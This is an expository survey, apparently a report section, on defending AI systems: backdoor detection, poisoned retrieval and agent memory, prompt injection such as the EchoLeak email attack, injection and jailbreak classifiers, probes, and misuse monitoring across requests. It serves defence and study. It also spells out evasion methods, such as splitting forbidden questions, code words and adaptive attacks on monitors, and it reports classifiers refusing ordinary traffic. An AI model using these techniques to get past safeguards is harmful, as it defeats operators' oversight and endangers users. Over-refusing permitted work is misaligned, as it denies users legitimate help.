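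Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One in *ToxScreen* made a model speak badly of a particular person whenever he came up, and a defender who did not already suspect this could not find it by searching through tokens. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

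Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one may work better here. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches the copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a large set of other prompts and add up the differences between their activations, layer by layer. Large differences suggest that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn.

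Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method ranked groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor and scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order averaged 0.18. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger, it scored only 0.40 against 0.17. When the researchers looked for memorized poison in one of their backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner does, they found only weak evidence, so the two approaches could complement each other. Their method produces a list of prompts to investigate but doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers also made sure that the test set contained some prompts close to the triggers, and an operator's own set might contain none.

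False alarms are another obstacle. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers first tried on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on a text-encoding format and some odd strings from ordinary models also set off alarms. Eight models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper does not claim one.

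### Watching the model in use

A backdoor that escapes these checks may still be detectable when it activates. One approach is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the model is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected activated backdoors this way with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

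This is one of the strongest results in the field, but it comes from models in which the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the signal may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in the models it examined, the trigger made a harmful request look harmless in the activations, so a probe that detects only signs of harm could miss it.

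*LLM Forensics* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features almost perfectly separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts. The backdoor only changed the language of the answer, and its triggers were fixed strings.

Published false-positive rates are still far too high for triggers that appear once in a million requests. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested an activation detector on two models that handle both images and text. On one, it caught 92.4% of 1,500 manipulated cases and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On the other, it caught all 500 manipulated cases and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. With one triggered request per million, even the 2.6% rate would mean about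 26,000 false alarms for each real one. The detector can identify the word that caused an alarm, which makes each alarm quicker to check.

A small test can also miss a high false-positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its detector's threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for 5% false positives, and checks it on 50 more. Even if none of the second 50 raised an alarm, the true rate could be nearly 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 clean prompts with no alarms.

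An operator that rents its model can't examine the model's activations, so it must rely on inputs and outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares the meaning of each answer with that of a set of safe answers and also asks questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on one backdoored model. If half the test cases contained the backdoor's trigger, the method caught 85% of them. A hospital should expect some false positives, because its model's answers vary far more in subject than those in a small test.

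Alber and colleagues instead checked the content of the answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. Claims that conflict with the graph, or have no support in it, are suspect. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The check does not depend on how an error got into the model, so it would also catch ordinary mistakes. It would probably do poorly on treatments too new to be in the graph, and on advice that is true in general but wrong for the patient.

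Operators can also look for rare strings that coincide with unusual outputs. Suppose a bank notices that its fraud model approved all 12 payments containing a certain reference code, although it approves only half of similar payments. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 4,096, but if the bank checks 100,000 such codes, about 24 will look equally suspicious by luck. The bank can test each suspicious code by rerunning the payments offline without it, and then adding it to payments that the model refused. If the decisions change both times, the model is responding to the code. The bank can do this without access to the model's weights, as long as it has recorded the inputs. With a language model, it would have to repeat each run several times.

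An attacker could avoid this check by choosing a common word as the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested one such word, "given", which appears in 23% of the clean coding instructions in its training data. A backdoor triggered by that word alone would activate so often that ordinary accuracy monitoring should detect it.

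## Finding hostile content in documents, retrieval stores and agent memory

An attacker can corrupt a language model's answers without changing its weights, because the answers also depend on what the model reads. The attacker can plant a document in a retrieval store (the collection a model searches before it answers), hide instructions in an email, or get a false entry into an agent's memory. An agent is a model that uses tools such as search or email to carry out tasks, and it may save notes between sessions.

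Hostile text can contain a false statement, instructions to the model (prompt injection), or both. Instructions usually change what the system does, so they can leave traces such as an unexpected search or message. A false statement may change only the content of an answer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital assistant can search a document store, draft messages and save notes. A referral letter from an outside clinic contains hostile text, and a doctor later asks about the patient's dose of a blood thinner.

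1. The letter arrives. The hospital can record who sent it and which account stored it, and can scan it for text that reads like instructions.
2. The doctor asks the question. The log now contains a statement of the task, with which a monitor can compare the later steps.
3. The search ranks documents by their similarity to the question and passes the top few to the model. The retrieval log may show that a new document comes up unusually often, or only for one narrow set of questions.
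4. The model drafts an answer from those documents. The hospital can test whether the answer depends on the letter alone.
5. The model may call tools. A question about a dose gives it no reason to open another patient's chart or write an email.
6. The answer reaches the doctor. A filter can check it for outside web addresses and missing citations.
7. The agent may save a note. If the note has no recorded origin, or came from the letter, someone should check it before the agent relies on it.

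Retrieval counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If most new documents are retrieved five times a month and one is retrieved 200 times, always for questions about blood thinners, that document could be poisoned, or it could be the hospital's new protocol on blood thinners. The high count is a reason to find out who added it. A poisoned document written for a question that doctors ask once a month would be retrieved too rarely to stand out.

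### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's email, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw as "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email and internal documents, follow the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The user's software then contacted that address automatically.

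Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps, and the attack got past each one. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that a classifier should have stopped the email, but the instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient. A filter on links in answers did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser would contact only approved sites, but one of them could pass the request on. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer's citations would not have led the user to the source.

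Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and rated it critical in an advisory published on 11 June, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

A monitor that looked only for odd tool calls would probably have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot did little more than an ordinary search. The better signals were an outside email among the sources for an internal question and an unfamiliar web address in the answer. Willison expects the same kind of data theft wherever a system combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out. An operator that cannot keep outside text away from its assistant can still block the channels through which the assistant could send data out.

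### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of this attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for relevant texts before answering. Planting five texts for each target question in a store of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) described an attack that needed only one text per question. The size of the store offers little protection, because the model reads only the top few results and the attacker writes the text to rank among them.

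Reading documents is an unreliable way to find hostile content. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 56.7% of the documents made with PoisonedRAG but only 14.7% of those made with a newer method. The annotators saw the texts in isolation, and a reader who knows the subject might catch more. A pharmacist, for example, might notice a wrong dose in a fluently written document.

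Automated checks on the text have similar trouble. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five signals for each document: phrases that try to override instructions, odd structure such as excessive capitals, contradictions within the document, contradictions with other retrieved documents, and a meaning far from that of the rest of the batch. Contradiction is the most useful signal for detecting a false statement, but only if the store also contains the correct information.

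*RAGuard* (2026) tested a classifier that judges documents by their text alone. On one dataset it caught about 23% of the poisoned documents, and 85% of the documents it flagged were poisoned. Half the documents in that test were poisoned, so the classifier must have flagged about 4% of the clean ones. At those rates, in a store of 100,000 documents with 100 poisoned ones, it would find about 23 of them and flag about 4,000 clean documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that filters for text with low probability under a language model also deleted a lot of clean content.

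The hospital can instead test which documents the answer depends on by rerunning the question once for each retrieved document, with that document left out. If the dose changes only when the referral letter is missing, the answer depends on the letter. Ten retrieved documents require ten extra runs, or more if the model's answers vary by chance, so the test makes sense mainly for high-stakes or suspicious answers.

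This test would expose a single planted text, but not five texts that state the same false dose, because removing any one of them would not change the answer. Removing all the documents from one source at once would help if the attacker used only one source. Many correct answers also depend on a single document, such as the only note that records an allergy.

Some newer methods measure this dependence without repeated runs. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) traces which retrieved words drive the answer. Its method caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. Adjusting its settings could reduce false alarms to fewer than one in ten harmless questions, though perhaps not at the same detection rate.

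Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, monitor the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. Attention was spread across the documents in normal answers but concentrated on the poisoned documents in attacked ones. The attacked answers were often more confident than normal ones, so an operator that sends only uncertain answers for human review would miss them. Like activations, attention is visible only to whoever runs the model.

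The most dependable control is to limit who can write to the store. A hospital can let only its pharmacy committee add dosing protocols and have a second person approve each change. It cannot do the same for referral letters, which come from outside, so it has to label them and decide how far to trust them.

### False entries in saved memory

A planted memory can affect every later session in which the agent retrieves it. Microsoft (2026) found businesses exploiting this for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

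Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including some in health and financial services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. These were attempts, so the count does not measure how many memories changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

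Microsoft advises security teams to search email, chat messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". It also advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. The link search needs no access to conversations with the assistant, which suits a law firm or hospital, but it misses prompts that use other words.

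Agents can also save false information without anyone clicking a link. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines corrupted tool results that an agent stores as part of its normal work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more readily, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how false memories affect his own company's memory software. He took 120 questions about past conversations and added three false memories for each, 360 in all, or 1.2% of the total. They were plain statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, with no instructions in them, so a screen that checks only the new text cannot identify them as false. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The software's screening rejected none of the 360, although it caught 83% of injected instructions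 in a separate test.

The software also labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived and ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = *wₛ* × similarity to the question + *wₜ* × trust in the channel + smaller terms

Memories from the user's own conversations have a trust score of 0.7, and those from untrusted channels have a score of 0. Other things being equal, a false memory from an untrusted channel therefore outranks a genuine one from the user's conversations if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × *wₜ* ÷ *wₛ*, where *wₜ* and *wₛ* are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights, this threshold is 0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions and scored 0.32 higher on similarity, so the defence made no measurable difference.

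Raising *wₜ* to 0.35 and lowering *wₛ* to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.54, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted and added no poison, the new weights cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. A hospital using these weights could miss every outside referral letter.

He suggests capping the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this. The cap would have to be tight, because the three false memories per question made up only a fifth of what the model read, and a 20% cap would have let them all in.

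Channel labels can also be wrong. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can disguise hostile text as internal material by passing it through the agent's own summaries. An agent that saves a summary should therefore give it the label of the least trusted document it draws on.

### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small model that reads each document or tool result before the main model does. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such classifiers on simulated agent work. Liu first replayed each task's correct tool calls without any attack, so every alarm was false, and then inserted known attacks. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench covers customer service. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

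The table shows five of the 15. The second column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks in which the classifier, at its default setting, flagged at least one harmless result. The other columns give the share of attacks it caught with its false-positive rate set at 1%.

| Classifier | Harmless tasks interrupted | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
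| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

An operator choosing a classifier by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and it labelled the message "Password updated." an attack with complete certainty. The training data also included most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard detected them no more often than instructions it had not been trained on. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text whose form resembles its training data.

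False-positive rates at the default settings ranged from zero to over 90%, and classifiers that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. An operator can measure a classifier's false-positive rate on its own harmless records, without any attacks, and should do so before buying, because even a 1% rate produces many false alarms when an agent reads many results. If Duke's Scout read ten results for each of its 80,465 tasks, a 1% rate would mean about 8,000 false alarms in eleven months.

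Liu's detection rates are probably higher than the classifiers would achieve in real use, because Liu set each threshold on the test data and used only a fixed set of attacks. Most of the classifiers also missed instructions to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task.

### Comparing actions with the task

A monitor can check whether the agent's behaviour fits the user's request, ignoring the wording of the document. In a simple version, Liu gave two general language models the request and each tool result, and asked them whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers caught.

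A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary, and compares the tool calls. If the same call appears in both runs, the document probably caused it, because the user's request was absent from the second run. In a hospital, for example, an attempt to email a patient's chart would be suspicious if it occurred in both runs.

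Fixed rules are simpler. If a doctor asks for a summary of one patient's admission, the software can refuse to open any other chart, whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, which works outside the model. Progent's developers reported that attacks adapted to it succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, which is encouraging, but they designed those attacks themselves. Comparing tool calls would not catch a false dose in a referral letter, because the doctor asked the model to read the letter and report the dose.

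### Attackers who adapt

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that a fixed benchmark tests each attack as written, while a real attacker can revise it until it works. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed needs fewer attempts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks with attacks tailored to each. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers tested and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. PIGuard's better resistance is less impressive because it also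 interrupted many harmless tasks in Liu's tests. MELON let through 76% of attacks that did not use knowledge of how the defence works and 95% of those that did.

Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a policy requiring staff to delete a temporary file. A classifier that blocked such text would also block real policies. EchoLeak posed the same problem. Better training data may not solve it, because whether the text is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted.

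These tests may overstate the danger to a particular hospital. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had large computing resources, and their automated attacks on classifiers used the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider sending a referral letter would not see. But several of the classifiers are free to download, so an attacker could practise on a private copy, where the hospital would not see the failed attempts, and send only the version that works.

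*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that its own detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first but none once the attacker adapted, although the sample was small. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which specially constructed strings evaded detectors that read a model's activations.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it does not rely on blocking every injection. It also limits which data Copilot can reach, blocks known ways of sending data out, and requires the user's approval for some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted. On Microsoft Learn, the company tells organisations to assume that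 some injections will succeed.

Microsoft has also kept adding classifiers. In July 2026 it introduced a scanner that checks email for injections before an assistant can read it, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that the scanner quarantines suspicious messages as if they were phishing. A hospital that uses it should check the quarantine for genuine referral letters.

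Microsoft's approach is persuasive for preventing data theft and unwanted actions, because a fixed rule can block these without recognising the attack. But a rule covers only the routes its designers thought of, and EchoLeak got through a link filter and a list of approved sites. Permissions and approval steps also do little against false statements in documents the assistant is supposed to read. To catch a false dose or contract term, the operator still has to check the answer against a source the document's sender could not have changed.

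## Detecting misuse within one request and across many

In prompt injection through documents, the user is usually innocent and the attacker is a third party. But the user may also be the adversary, and may want instructions for a weapon, a cheap copy of the model or help breaking into a network. Developers and operators can check each request separately, but they can detect some misuse only by looking for patterns across many requests.

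### Classifiers for requests and answers

A misuse classifier estimates how likely another model's traffic is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, so it can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new ones.

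The output classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts off the answer if the score crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it, but they may see the start of a harmful one. During testing, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which for a while looked like a successful jailbreak.

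Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten such questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to use.

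A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, was more practical. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that used disguises missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers prepared the jailbreak attempts in advance, so these results do not cover attackers who adapt.

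### Reading the request and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways to get past the original pair of classifiers. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to put them together, so the input classifier never receives the question whole. The attacker can also tell the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. An output classifier that checks the answer without the request may mistake it for a recipe.

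These tricks make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two such attacks to a difficult science test, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside its request. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but used 50% more compute than the original pair because a larger model read every answer.

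### Probes and cascades

A cascade reduces the cost by giving all traffic a cheap check and passing only doubtful cases to an expensive one:

cost per request = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check

In Anthropic's first cascade, a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier that needed three times as much compute. The cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. Most of that went to the initial screening, so the next step was to reduce its compute to almost nothing.

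A linear probe, the weighted sum of activations described earlier for backdoors, needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. When the probe checked traffic first and passed on 5.5% of it for further checking, the computation required fell by another factor of eight.

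A cascade can catch only the harmful requests that its lightweight first check flags. If that check flags 98% of them and the second check catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Anthropic therefore set a low threshold for the first check, where a false alarm leads only to a second look. For flagged requests, the final system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

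The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
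| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are impressive, but the evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final design and 13 in 695,000 on the original. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final design about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounties and questions between tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

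The final refusal rate of 0.05% is more fairly compared with the 0.073% in the table, which comes from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. They compare it instead with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500, most of them probably harmless. The probe alone also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which could be a nuisance for a hospital laboratory.

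### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These closely resemble requests from people who defend networks and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. The Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on types of traffic that differed from the training data. They also tried using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, with a prompt that told it what to look for.

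| Test | Simple averaging probe | Probe the researchers selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
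| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that Gemini disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages over every token. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring +5, sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The average is about −1, so the probe doesn't flag the input. The selected probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, so the surrounding code doesn't lower the score.

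Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long harmless inputs, because they offer more chances for one. The selected probe wrongly flagged 1.2% of these inputs, while a variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82%. Training on long inputs also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

The researchers then built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies the rest. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error score, although the uncertainty is wide. The error score counts a wrongly flagged ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the score suits a public service better than an organisation that fears a single serious attack.

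Google has put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt, and the last row of the table supports this. An electricity company testing its own defences would also send many requests like those in the second row, and would need a way to get them approved.

### Altered images and payments

Attackers can also target predictive models by slightly altering an input. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels in a medical image by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of cancer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces the log-odds by 50,000 ×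 0.01 × 0.01 = 5. That is enough to lower the estimated probability of cancer from 92% to 8%, and a doctor would probably notice no difference in the image.

Real image models are more complicated but have the same weakness, which Kramár and colleagues call an unsolved problem in machine learning. A hospital can slightly blur the image, rerun the model and have a radiologist review the image if the score changes sharply. An attacker who expects this can design an alteration that survives blurring, so the hospital should also compare the file with the scanner's original.

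A criminal who wants to fool a fraud model can vary the amount, the time and the merchant until a payment goes through. Each attempt may look ordinary. The bank can see the pattern only by grouping attempts that share a card, a device or a merchant.

### Patterns across requests

Users of language models leave similar patterns. The table lists four, the signals that might reveal each, and an innocent activity that could produce the same signals.

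| Misuse | Signals across requests | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a refused request | Several refusals, then very similar requests within minutes, perhaps from a second account | A toxicologist whose ordinary work triggers refusals |
| Splitting harmful work into innocent parts | Requests that fit together as one project, notes carried between sessions, accounts that share files or payment details | A large engineering project |
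| Copying a model | High total volume, the same template in every request, activity at all hours, many linked accounts | A company that tests a model before buying it |
| Using stolen credentials | A sudden change in location, working hours, subject or volume on an established account | A new team or supplier that starts using the account |

Refusal history is the simplest of these signals. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests at random, only about two in 100,000 innocent accounts will have three or more refusals in their first 100 requests, so three refusals would be a strong reason to look closer. In practice, refusals cluster in some innocent accounts, such as that of a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day, so the monitor also has to take into account whether the user has a legitimate reason to ask about the subject.

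Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected most of them, but the laboratory used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A classifier that checks each request separately could block most such attempts and still miss the few the attacker needed, whereas counting refusals across requests would have revealed the test while it was under way.

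Misuse is harder to detect when it is split across many requests. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work between sessions, so no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses. Each request for a price or a list of suppliers looked ordinary.

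Sometimes the harm lies entirely outside the text. One Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human, but used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which many customers use legitimately. The deception was apparent only from the operation as a whole, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people.

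An attacker who steals credentials can send requests under someone else's name. Thieves usually take an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer's software. Anthropic reports that one criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks, and that a political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

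Request volume alone may not reveal that a key has been stolen. If a hospital sends about 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 500, a thief who adds 300 a day will not stand out. The hospital can still find the extra requests by comparing the developer's usage records with its own logs, because the thief's requests never passed through the hospital's software. If the service allows it, the hospital can also restrict the key to its own network addresses.

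### Adding up weak evidence

A request that means little alone can matter as part of a series. Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and each request it sends is of a kind 1.5 times as likely from a misuser as from an innocent user. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each request. They start at 1 to 9,999, so after *n* requests

probability of misuse = 1.5ⁿ ÷ (1.5ⁿ + 9,999)

| Requests | 1.5ⁿ | Probability of misuse |
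|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.57% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 95% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The total starts at ln(1 ÷ 9,999) ≈ −9.2, each request adds ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41, and misuse becomes more likely than not at the 23rd request. A system that keeps nothing between requests cannot compute this sum, so it gives the thirtieth request the same 0.015% as the first. The system could keep just a running total for each account instead of the text, but an investigator would then have no text to check.

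Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that screening under zero data retention checked requests individually and could miss attacks spread over several of them, and that Anthropic has now added monitoring across requests for customers with zero data retention.

The monitor must also count evidence of innocence. Suppose 30% of misusers' requests and 20% of innocent users' requests concern network scanning. Each scanning request then multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, and every other request multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875. An account with 20 scanning requests and 30 others has a 0.6% probability of misuse, but a monitor that counted only the scanning requests would put it at 25%. Such a monitor would eventually flag every busy security team.

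The calculation also assumes that requests are independent within each group, so that among misusers, and separately among innocent users, one request gives no information about the next. Real requests are related because people make them while working on projects. Once a security engineer has asked about scanning one network, nineteen more questions on the same job add little evidence. If 20 requests contain only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability of misuse is 0.08% instead of 25%.

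Dependence between requests can also make the evidence stronger. Questions about a phone's motion sensors, a camera that tracks objects and the control of small fins might each be common, but few innocent customers would ask all three for one project. Multiplying the separate ratios would understate the combined evidence, so a monitor for work split across requests has to judge them together, usually with a language model that reads a summary of the account's activity.

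Attackers can also distort the sum. If someone divides 30 requests equally between ten accounts, each account has three, and the probability for each is only 0.03% unless the monitor links the accounts. When a key is stolen, the owner's many innocent requests dilute the thief's. Resellers create a similar problem by putting many customers behind one account.

The ratio of 1.5 is an estimate based on the few misusers that the developer has already caught. If the true ratio is 1.3, the probability after 30 requests is 21%, not 95%. Even if 95% is correct, one flagged account in 20 is innocent, which is a good reason to investigate before closing a hospital's account.

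### Copying a model

Distillation means training a student model on the answers of a teacher model. It is a standard and legitimate technique when the teacher's owner agrees. Without permission, it can give a competitor much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

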